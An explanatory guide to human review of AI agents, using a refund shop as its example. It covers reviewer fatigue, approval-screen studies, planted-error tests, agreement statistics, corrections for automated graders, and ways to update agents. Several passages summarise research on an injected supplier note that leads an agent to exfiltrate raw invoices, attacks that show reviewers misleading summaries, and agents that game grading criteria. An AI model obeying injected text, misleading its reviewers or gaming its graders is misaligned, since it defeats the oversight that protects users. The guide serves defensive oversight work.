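Asking reviewers to approve fewer, more important decisions can reduce fatigue. The 39% rejection rate for plans is the best evidence that people engage more with larger decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with programming agents, suggests that agents should confirm a task's goal and scope before starting, instead of only asking about single actions along the way.

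Wang and colleagues found that the common ways products reduce approval prompts either let the agent do more without review or depend on a sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the agent can do little damage. A user who clicks "always allow" also approves every later action of that kind, including ones she would have rejected. A sandbox protects her only if it is configured correctly.

The shop can group refunds that depend on the same fact, though it can't merge unrelated ones into one decision. If the courier loses a van with 70 parcels, reviewing each refund separately would take seven hours. A reviewer could instead confirm the loss with the courier once and approve the refunds as a list. Before she sees the list, a simple program should compare each claim with the courier's record and remove any that don't match, because one false claim among 70 is easy to overlook.

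### Showing the evidence beside the request

An attentive reviewer can still make the wrong decision if the screen doesn't show what she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the problem.

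The researchers tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
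| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The fourth screen had a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that showed this. It included no judgment about whether this broke the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Replacing the log with the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this effect is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did equally badly with the two screens, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests on each.

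The study also can't show whether better screens prevent fatigue. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe, far more than most reviewers would see. Participants took at least twice as long with the fuller screens as with the short description, and found them more demanding. But on a refund case, a reviewer already spends much of her six minutes finding the order and the policy, so a screen that puts them next to the customer's message might save time.

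The evidence has to come from the system's records rather than the agent's account of them. If the agent overlooked the zip, its summary will omit it too, so the reviewer needs the customer's own words. Attackers can also use summaries to mislead reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

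Adding explanations may not help; Naito notes that they have often failed to reduce automation bias. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find errors faster also made them wrongly confident. Screen layout also matters. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other, and eight participants described switching between them, which often made them miss actions. Even so, people who supervised the agent were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

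### Requiring a reason for approval

To counter anchoring, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's. At important moments, the screen could also show a question about what evidence would change the reviewer's mind. These ideas come from research on other kinds of AI assistance, and Mitchell and colleagues don't measure how much these steps would improve the review of agents. They do report early evidence that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

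For a late return, the shop could show the reviewer the customer's message, the order and the policy, and ask her which rule applies and which sentence in the message supports it. She would see the agent's refusal only after answering. A reviewer who has to look for that sentence is much more likely to notice the zip. Approving a decision would also take as much work as rejecting it, so she wouldn't be tempted to approve just to save time.

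A free-text box would probably be less effective, since a tired reviewer can paste "complies with policy" into it 80 times a day. Requiring a reason for every case would also make the queue much longer. If the shop required a reason only for the riskiest quarter of the escalated cases, and each took an extra minute, the mean wait would stay below five minutes.

### Limiting shifts and keeping some cases for people

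In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If more cases arrive than the reviewers can take within that limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks as well.

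The evidence for any particular limit on a reviewer's caseload is weak. The testers in Anthropic's study did worse after 50 prompts, but a prompt takes seconds and a refund case takes minutes. Turan's fatigue curve comes from a model, not measurements of people. Each of the shop's reviewers judges 80 cases a day, and nobody knows whether that is too many.

Breaks also reduce capacity. If the lost time is treated as slower reviewing, the queueing formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on waiting time. Five minutes' rest in every hour would raise the shop's mean wait from 3.3 minutes to about seven, and ten minutes' rest would raise it to more than half an hour. To give its reviewers breaks, the shop will therefore need a sixth reviewer or a lower escalation rate.

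Breaks don't restore lost skill. To restore it, Reid and colleagues recommend having people make some decisions themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. Neither group measured how much practice is enough. The shop could give each reviewer two of her 80 daily cases without the agent's decision. This would add little or no work because she has to review those cases anyway.

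If the shop picks these cases at random, it can also measure anchoring. Suppose reviewers reach a different decision from the agent in 25% of the cases they judge unaided, but overturn only 17% when they see the agent's decision first. That would suggest that seeing the agent's decision leads them to accept some decisions they would otherwise have rejected. With ten unaided cases a day across the team, the shop could tell a difference of this size from chance after about a month.

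### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The shop can measure its reviewers' catch rate by putting decisions it knows to be wrong into the queue. Anthropic's experiment tested reviewers this way, with one planted error per session.

Suppose the shop plants three wrong decisions a day among the 400 real decisions for 20 working days. The planted cases look ordinary, but the system doesn't carry them out even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewing all 60 takes six hours. The reviewers catch 42, so the estimated catch rate is 42 / 60 = 70%.

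With only 60 cases, chance has a large effect on this estimate. Statisticians often use the Wilson interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 60, the interval is 0.69 ± 0.11, or about 57% to 80%. Even at 57%, reviewing a risky case would prevent $11.40 of harm for $4 of time, so the test is precise enough to show that these reviews are worthwhile.

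A test with 60 planted errors isn't precise enough to show when reviewers get tired. Suppose the shop planted half of them in the morning and half in the late afternoon, and reviewers caught 24 of the 30 morning errors and 18 of the 30 afternoon ones. That drop from 80% to 60% could still be due to chance. The shop would have to continue the test for several months before it had enough evidence to change anyone's shifts.

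The estimate also depends on which errors the shop plants. If they are all obvious, such as a $900 refund on a $90 coat, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and still miss the zips. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying real cases. The shop could have experienced staff judge past decisions without a time limit, then compare their verdicts with those reviewers give under the normal load. It should include correct decisions as well as wrong ones, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The shop also has to keep records of what its agent and reviewers did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

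Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff. Judging the shop's reviewers this way would be unpopular. It would also be unfair, because each reviewer sees only about 12 of the 60 planted errors, and one who catches nine of 12 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 47% to 91%.

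## Recording verdicts and extending them with automated graders

When the reviewer overturns the refusal for the coat with the broken zip, the customer gets the $240 whatever the reviewer writes down. But anyone who later wants to correct the agent or count its errors has only the record to work from. Good records also let the shop build an automated grader for the decisions its five reviewers never see, and measure how often that grader is wrong.

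### What to record

The table compares two records of the coat verdict.

| Field | Recorded badly | Recorded well |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | – | The customer's full message, the order, the returns policy and the agent's draft refusal |
| Agent version | – | Release 14 |
| Verdict | Rejected | Rejected |
| Correction | – | Refund $240 |
| Reason | – | The message says the zip has come apart, but the agent treated this as an ordinary late return |
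| Rule applied | – | 90 days for faulty goods |
| How widely it applies | – | Every late return where the customer reports a fault, in any words |
| Time taken | 5 minutes 40 seconds | 5 minutes 40 seconds |

If a reviewer records only "rejected", someone reading it a month later may not be able to tell whether the customer was owed a refund, the letter was rude, or the agent should have asked for a photograph first. Recording the reviewer's correction as well makes the reason clear and gives later tests a right answer to compare with the agent's.

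The reason for a verdict should point to evidence. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work when users falsely accuse them of mistakes, experts quote the message or tool event that supports each label. Someone else can then check the verdict without rereading the run.

A record of what the reviewer saw helps explain a wrong verdict. If the screen cut off the customer's message before the zip, the shop should fix the screen rather than blame the reviewer. The team can use the recorded agent version to check whether a later release may already have fixed the agent's error.

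Recording the rule and its scope keeps exceptions from becoming policy. If the manager gives a loyal customer a late refund as a favour, the verdict looks the same as the one about the coat, but it applies only to that customer. An agent that learned from it without knowing this might start refunding late returns in general.

Reviewers don't have time to fill in eight fields by hand. The system can store the screen, the version and the time automatically, and the reviewer can pick the rule from a list. If she wrote a reason only when rejecting a decision, and each reason took an extra minute, the mean wait would rise from 3.3 minutes to about 4.2.

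### What an unedited approval shows

Approvals are harder to interpret than written corrections, which show that the reviewer found something to correct. A reviewer may click "approve" after checking everything, because the decision seemed poor but tolerable, or to shorten the queue.

The value of an approval therefore depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. Before review, 75% of escalated decisions are right. If reviewers approve all of those and catch 70% of the errors, 91% of their approvals are right. If they catch only 20% of the errors, 79% are right.

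The shop should store "approved without changes" as a separate category, not as proof that the agent was right. Before such a case goes into a test set, a second reviewer should judge it without seeing the first verdict. Approvals that took eight seconds are best left out of the test set.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently judge the same 100 escalated cases. Both approve 70, both reject 14, and each approves eight that the other rejects. Their 84% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because each reviewer approves 78% of cases, and two people who approved 78% at random would often agree by chance.

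Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieve:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The chance that both approve is 0.78 × 0.78, and the chance that both reject is 0.22 × 0.22, so *p*ₑ is 0.66. Then:

*κ* = (0.84 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.53

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If each reviewer had approved half of the cases, the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68. Raw percentages are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different approval rates. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students judged whether agents had completed tasks on a phone, and pairs of them agreed on 88.4% of runs. That is only slightly above the refund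 reviewers' 84%, but kappa would be roughly 0.77 because about half of the phone runs were successes.

Comparing pairs of reviewers helps to explain low agreement. Turan used simulated reviewers to label a programming agent's actions. Kappa was 0.71 between the cautious reviewer and the one focused on strict compliance, but 0.42 between the cautious reviewer and the pragmatic one. Random carelessness would have lowered agreement for every pair, so this pattern suggests that the reviewers differed in how much risk they would accept.

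### Why reviewers disagree

The reasons in the two records usually show why the reviewers disagreed. Suppose one reviewer upheld the refusal because the coat was late, and the other paid the refund because of the zip. The first reviewer missed a fact, so the shop should correct her verdict. If several reviewers miss the same kind of fact, the shop should also change the screen, perhaps by moving the customer's message to the top.

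Now suppose both reviewers noticed a worn lining, but only one thinks it counts as "faulty". More training wouldn't help, because the policy doesn't specify whether it does. The policy's owner has to settle that in writing, and someone then has to revisit the earlier verdicts that depended on it.

Reviewers can also agree on the facts and the rule and still reach different verdicts. For example, a customer reports her fourth faulty coat of the year. One reviewer pays immediately, while the other, who is less willing to risk fraud, wants to see the coat first. The manager responsible for the losses can decide how much risk to take, or the shop can accept both verdicts. If it accepts both, it shouldn't count the agent as wrong for choosing either.

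The shop could settle disputed cases with the procedure from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Two experts label the same runs separately, without knowing which agent produced them or how an automated grader judged them. A third expert reads both explanations and the original material, then decides. The first two labels stay on file so that the shop can calculate kappa and notice when a rule is unclear. Wang, Gu and colleagues instead had their annotators discuss each disagreement until they agreed on a label. This needs no third person, but the more confident annotator may win the argument.

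### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers also change their minds about what counts as a good result. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine practitioners build automatic checks for a language model's output. Most worked on lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. The practitioners graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a tool called EvalGen used the grades to select checks that matched their preferences.

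Grading led participants to add criteria when they met a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and to reinterpret criteria they already had. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Two others first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. One of these two twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

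Three participants also found it hard to keep every criterion in mind while giving a single grade, which is another reason not to assume that an approval means every criterion was met. The study was small and its sessions lasted about an hour, so it doesn't show how far standards move over months. But its explanation is convincing. People need criteria to grade, and they discover some of those criteria only by grading.

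*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for drift between two rounds of rating research ideas. Participants rated some ideas in both rounds as controls, and the researchers subtracted each person's change on the controls from that person's second-round ratings of the AI's ideas. Without this correction, the AI could have looked better just because raters had become more generous.

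The shop could do something similar by putting 50 old cases back into the queue every quarter with the earlier verdicts hidden. If the same reviewers rejected 12 of them in March and 22 in June, they have probably become stricter, and the agent may be no worse even if its measured error rate has risen. The stricter standard may well be better, and if it is, the shop should write it down with a date and regrade any old cases it still uses for testing.

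### Building a grader from human verdicts

The reviewers see 440 of the shop's 2,000 daily decisions, including the random sample. An automated grader can check all 2,000. The grader is usually a language model that applies written criteria, although a simple program is better for exact checks, such as whether a refund exceeds the price paid.

The criteria should come from reading real cases. One of Shankar's participants thought everybody should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of professional tasks with more than 16,000 human-written criteria. Each criterion must name a concrete target, the expected outcome and the evidence that would confirm it, so that only one verdict is possible. "Handles faults properly" would fail this test. A usable criterion would be: "If the customer reports a fault in any words, the agent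 applies the 90-day limit. Evidence: the sentence in the message and the delivery date."

*Skill Coverage* (2026), a paper on testing agents' skills, gives a sensible order for the next steps. Two people first apply the criteria to the same sample to check whether the criteria work for humans. The grader then labels that sample, and the researchers compare its labels with the human ones. They freeze the grader's instructions and run the grader on everything only after this comparison.

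The final test has to use cases that nobody used while writing those instructions. Otherwise the grader may do well only because its designers adjusted the wording until it got those cases right. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports that systems that use models as graders rarely keep the test cases separate from those used to write the instructions. If the shop had 600 cases with settled verdicts, it could use 200 to refine the instructions and keep 400 for one test at the end.

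The people who label the test cases shouldn't see the grader's verdicts. In the agreement study for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, three experts labelled 100 runs this way, using the same information the grader received. Comparing their labels with the grader's verdicts shows whether the grader judges that information as an expert would. But if the shop's grader received only the agent's summary, experts who read the same summary would miss the zip too, so the shop's reviewers should work from the full run.

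Suppose the 400 test cases contain 100 wrong decisions and 300 correct ones. The grader flags 80 of the wrong decisions and 15 of the correct ones, so it catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions. The shop needs both figures, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. The shop also needs to include ordinary cases in the test, because correct decisions are probably harder to recognise in escalated cases.

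### How well graders match people on agents' work

In the phone study, Wang, Gu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of grading method and model on 931 runs. The graders agreed with the settled human labels on 76% to 91% of the runs. A simple method that gave the model a sample of screenshots was best with three of the five models and nearly best with the other two, so more elaborate methods added little.

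The models tended to make opposite mistakes. The researchers examined runs that at least four of five grading methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that the graders had marked as failures, often because they relied too much on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the graders had marked as successes. Typically the agent had done only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate, but a team that switches models could still replace a strict grader with a lenient one.

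Other measurements are similar or better. In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, human and automated scores correlated at 0.85. The grader was too lenient in 79 of the 148 disagreements over single criteria and too strict in the other 69. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) used grading notes for each part of a task and reported kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. Those values are high, but one comparison covered only 20 runs with 73 parts, and the researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

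Long runs are harder to grade because whether a step makes sense can depend on hundreds of earlier ones. The grader in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, therefore judges each step separately. It identifies the part of the task the step was meant to advance and decides whether the step made progress.

A grader's verdicts may also depend little on its criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations about health by reversing the meaning of the criteria while leaving the answers unchanged. A grader that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdicts too, but the verdicts reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The refund shop can easily run the same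 test. If it tells the grader that faulty goods have a 30-day limit and the verdict on the coat doesn't change, the grader isn't using the rule.

### Correcting the grader's count

Suppose the grader flags 11% of the agent's runs. The agent's error rate is not 11%, because some flags are wrong and the grader misses some errors. The correction needs only the two rates from the test:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

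= (0.11 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 8%

Of a day's 2,000 decisions, 160 are wrong, and the grader flags 128 of them. It also flags 92 of the 1,840 correct decisions, so it flags 220 in total, or 11% of the day's decisions. The 92 false flags outnumber the 32 missed errors because far more decisions are correct than wrong.

The uncorrected count also understates improvement. If the shop halved the agent's error rate to 4%, the share flagged would fall only from 11% to 8%, because the false flags would remain.

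Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for automated graders and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the test of the grader and the count. For the shop, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 11%, even if the grader has read a month's decisions. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, which is estimated from 15 flags among 300 correct decisions. To narrow the interval, the shop should label more correct decisions, which are easy to find among the cases it doesn't escalate.

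Scores need the correction even when the grader agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's demonstration, a real grader had "substantial agreement" with human raters on cases set aside for testing, but its uncorrected scores still produced a difference that looked highly significant and didn't exist. A grader that scores one agent slightly more leniently than another can agree with people nearly all the time, and with enough runs its bias will look like a real difference between the agents.

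### Rechecking the grader when the agent changes

The correction works only while the grader's two error rates stay the same. Suppose release 15 of the refund agent writes more persuasive letters, and the grader now catches 60% of the agent's errors instead of 80%. If the agent is still wrong 8% of the time, the grader will flag 9.4% of runs. With the old rates, the formula would give an error rate of 5.9%, and the shop would wrongly conclude that the agent had improved.

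Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found differences of this kind in real data. He had two models grade answers from two others and scored each grader by its catch rate minus its false-flag rate. The shop's grader scores 0.75 on this measure. On mathematics questions, one of Fiedler's graders scored 0.64 for the first model's answers and 0.67 for the second's. On biology, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in a case like this, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the wrong model. These were exam questions, and two releases of the same agent would probably differ less than two unrelated models, but the shop can't know that without checking.

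So the shop should have people label a new sample after each release and measure both rates again. This matters most if it has trained the agent to score well with the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that an agent can learn to satisfy the letter of a criterion while violating its spirit. If only the grader changes, the shop can run the new grader on the cases it has already labelled.

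### Combining many machine grades with a few human verdicts

If the shop has to label a fresh sample anyway, it can use those labels more efficiently. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that starts from the human verdicts and uses the grader to adjust for a sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

Suppose people label 400 decisions chosen at random from a month's 40,000 and find that 9% are wrong. The grader flags 12% of those 400, but only 11% of all 40,000. The sample therefore contains more suspicious-looking decisions than usual, and it probably contains more errors too. The estimate is:

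error rate = human rate in the sample + *λ* × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

In the original method, the weight *λ* is 1, so the estimate is 9% + (11% − 12%) = 8%. It is right on average even if the grader is biased, because the bias affects both flagged shares and cancels out.

But a bad grader adds noise, which can make the result less precise than the human verdicts alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing the grader's weight, *λ*, from the data, so a poor grader counts for less. For the shop's grader, the best weight is about 0.56, which gives 8.4%.

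| Method, with the same 400 human verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | ±3.1 points |
| Human verdicts alone | ±2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 1 | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, *λ* = 0.56 | ±2.0 points |

With the best weight, 400 human verdicts are as informative as nearly 700 would be without the grader. Rogan and Gladen's correction does worse than ignoring the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples. The correction's advantage is that the shop can reuse old labels when the mix of cases changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

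The gain from prediction-powered inference depends on how well the grader's verdicts correlate with human ones. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a grader worth using if the square of that correlation is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The shop's grader, which catches four errors in five, just meets the first threshold, at 0.42. Arawjo's software gives no result with fewer than 15 human labels.

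The human sample has to be random, so the shop can't use the 8,000 verdicts a month it already has on escalated cases. 25% of escalated decisions are wrong, and the grader would flag about 24% of them, so the original method would give 25% + (11% − 24%) = 12% instead of 8%. A subtler problem arises if reviewers find errors in shoe returns one week and label more shoe returns the next. Most of these methods assume that earlier verdicts don't influence which cases people label, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out, although some newer ones allow that influence. For the refund shop, it is simpler to draw the 400 cases at random before anyone starts reading.

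## Changing the agent without retraining it

If the refund agent overlooks ten faults a day, it repeats the mistake 300 times in a 30-day cycle of changes and 30 times in a three-day cycle. If reviewers see and catch these mistakes as often as the agent's other errors, about 44% never reach a customer. The rest cost the shop $80 each, or about $450 a day. This one kind of mistake therefore costs about $13,500 over the 30-day cycle and $1,350 over the three-day cycle.

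A mistake that happens once a month would cost about $45 over the slow cycle, so it can wait for the next regular release. A quick fix could also leave the shop worse off, for example if it stopped the ten wrong refusals but granted 15 refunds the policy forbids.

Retraining the model is usually the slowest way to correct an agent. Quicker fixes change the text the model receives or the software around it.

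### Five places to put a correction

Suppose the shop accepts the reviewer's correction about the coat with the broken zip, so the 90-day limit applies to late returns with a reported fault. The shop could store this rule in five places.

| Place | What the shop adds | When it has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Before refusing a late return, check the whole message for any report of a fault." | On every request |
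| Rule in code | If the agent refuses a return 31 to 90 days after delivery and the message contains "broken", "torn" or "fault", hold the refusal for a reviewer | Whenever the condition is true |
| Memory | "WHEN a late return mentions a fault THEN apply the 90-day limit." | When the agent searches its memory and finds the note |
| Worked example | The coat case, with the right decision and the reason | On every request that includes the example |
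| Skill document | A page on late returns, with the checks in order | When the agent opens the page |

Instructions are the text that the model receives at the start of every run. Someone can edit them in minutes, and the edit applies to every request. But the model may not follow a given sentence, especially when it is one of 200. A sentence about faults can also change decisions that nobody was thinking of.

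A rule in code applies every time and always gives the same result. It takes longer to add because a programmer has to write and release it. It also handles ordinary language badly. The rule in the table would hold a refusal if the customer wrote "it's my own fault for ordering the wrong size", but would miss one if the customer wrote that the zip had come apart.

A memory is a store of short notes outside the model. A new note can take effect in the next run, and the shop can keep thousands of notes without making every request longer. But the agent has to find the right note, and in the coat case it might not. If it has overlooked the zip, it will search for "late return, no fault" and may never see the note about faults.

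Worked examples take little work to produce, since every corrected case is already one. But they are long, and the model may copy an irrelevant detail, such as the price. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave a model as many solved tasks as would fit in its input. Its average score on AppWorld, a test in which agents use everyday apps, rose only from 42.4 to 46.0.

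A skill document describes the procedure for one kind of task, and the agent opens it when such a task arrives. This keeps the main instructions short, and the document has room for a whole sequence of checks. It takes more work to write than a single note, and it has no effect if the agent doesn't open it.

### Too narrow, too broad and about right

Wherever the shop puts the correction, it first has to decide which cases it covers. One verdict on one coat is compatible with very different rules:

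- **Too narrow:** "WHEN a customer returns a coat with a broken zip after 41 days THEN refund it."
- **Too broad:** "WHEN a customer returns goods within 90 days THEN refund them."
- **About right:** "WHEN goods come back 31 to 90 days after delivery and the customer reports a fault anywhere in the message, in any words, THEN apply the 90-day limit and quote the sentence that reports the fault. IF it is unclear whether the damage is a fault or ordinary wear, THEN ask a reviewer."

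Suppose the shop tries all three on one day's late returns, which include ten faults the agent overlooked and 150 requests it was right to refuse.

| Rule | Overlooked faults put right | Correct refusals turned into refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 1 of 10 | 0 of 150 |
| Too broad | 10 of 10 | 150 of 150 |
| About right | 9 of 10 | 2 of 150 |

The broad rule fixes every overlooked fault. It would save the shop $800 a day but cost it $12,000. The rule that fits still makes three mistakes. It misses a customer who sent a photograph instead of describing the damage, and it pays two who disliked the colour and called it a defect.

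The reviewer's note on how widely her verdict applies is the best guide to how broadly a rule should apply, but other corrections also help. Reviewers catch about four overlooked faults a day, so by the next morning the shop could compare the coat's zip with, say, a split sole and a broken strap, and see that the rule shouldn't be limited to coats.

### From a correction to a checked rule

Agent Gym, the Google Cloud framework in which a model drafts a rule and an expert approves it, corrects the agent's output in a separate layer without editing the agent. Omran and colleagues write that each rule has a list of conditions built from 21 kinds of comparison, such as whether a number exceeds a limit or a text contains a word. The rule applies only if every condition is true, and the check doesn't use a language model.

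The rule then either replaces a field with a known value, asks a language model to work out a few specific fields, or, if the agent stopped too early, has a model finish the job. For the coat, the conditions might be a refusal, a delay of 31 to 90 days and a word from a list of faults, and a model would then redo the decision. The shop would have to place this layer before the payment step, since editing the output won't recover money already paid.

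Agent Gym also looks for errors that no expert has reported. A model compares each decision with a written book of business rules, and the system reports a violation only if three separate runs find it. This method doesn't need known right answers, so it would suit refusals, where the shop may never learn the right answer. However, the three runs aren't independent because they use the same model, which could easily misread the policy on worn linings in all three.

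Without human review, the safety check will gradually make good rules too narrow. It applies a draft rule to a sample of past cases and lists every other case that matches. If it finds unintended matches, the model narrows the rule by adding conditions such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts. But the matches would also include cases the rule is meant for, such as other customers with broken zips. Someone has to look at the extra matches and judge whether changing the decisions in those cases would be a mistake.

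Omran and colleagues built a working version of their framework for one task, processing invoices, and published the code and software tests. They don't report how long a correction takes to become a rule, so it isn't clear whether the framework shortens the learning delay, its main claimed benefit.

### An agent that takes notes on its corrections

The evidence on memory is much better. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested whether an agent could improve from verdicts and corrections while its model stayed the same. The agent served simulated bank customers on 97 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It had to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, and it solved a task only if the bank's database ended up exactly right. It went through all 97 tasks four times, starting a fresh conversation for each attempt.

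One version of the agent kept no notes. Another learned after each conversation only whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

The agents with a memory then wrote a lesson as a WHEN–THEN rule, which they could look up in later conversations. After a success, the rule recorded the action that had worked. After a failure, an agent given only the verdict could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. An agent given the correction had to copy the decisive details, such as the name of the right account, exactly into the rule, and the software did not save a rule that left them out.

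| Model | Feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdicts and corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdicts and corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

Verdicts alone raised Mistral Large's success rate to 1.6 times the original, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks without memory. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts alone. This is a good reason to ask reviewers to write down the right answer when they reject a wrong one.

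These averages include the first attempt, before the agent had any notes on the task, so they understate how well it did by the fourth. On that attempt, Mistral Large solved 23 tasks with corrections and Sonnet 5 solved 48. Mistral Large still failed three-quarters of the tasks, although it had already received the right answer to nearly all of them. After solving a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 65% of the time, only slightly more than the 61% it managed without memory. Sonnet 5 repeated its successes 83% of the time, compared with 70% without memory.

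The agent also got more reliable feedback in the experiment than it would in a shop, where reviewers make mistakes. The experiment's feedback was always right because the benchmark included the correct answers. If the shop's reviewers wrongly overturned 2% of the correct decisions they saw, they would make six wrong corrections a day alongside 70 right ones. Saving every correction automatically would then add about 180 wrong rules in 30 days, and the agent would apply each of them repeatedly.

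The tasks also recurred, and there is little sign that the notes helped with new ones. In the first round, the agent had notes from most of the earlier tasks by the time it reached the later ones, yet it did about as well overall as the agent without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. They also argue that the agent wasn't merely looking up answers, since every conversation was different and it had to recognise the situation. That is fair, and situations often recur in refund work. The result therefore supports using memory for faults that the agent repeatedly overlooks, but doesn't show that it helps with problems the agent has never met.

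The researchers also ran each version only once, and they work for the company that sells the memory system. But they released their software and data, so others can check the result.

The notes also helped a model that hadn't written them. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, compared with the 17.0% it averaged while building its own. Sonnet 5 rose to 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes. A shop that switched models could keep its notes, although Tablan and colleagues cite other research in which an agent did worse with borrowed notes than with none.

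### Programs that rewrite the instructions

The shop's staff can turn corrections into better instructions by hand. Prompt optimisers do it automatically, and the newer ones learn from written comments as well as scores. One of the best known is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe as a loop:

1. The program picks one version of the instructions from a pool, which at first contains only the current one.
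2. It runs the agent on a few training cases and collects the runs, the scores and any written feedback.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions.
4. The program tries the new version on the same cases and discards it if the score hasn't improved.
5. If the score has improved, the program tests the version on a separate set of validation cases and adds it to the pool.
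6. When the budget runs out, it returns the version with the best average on the validation cases.

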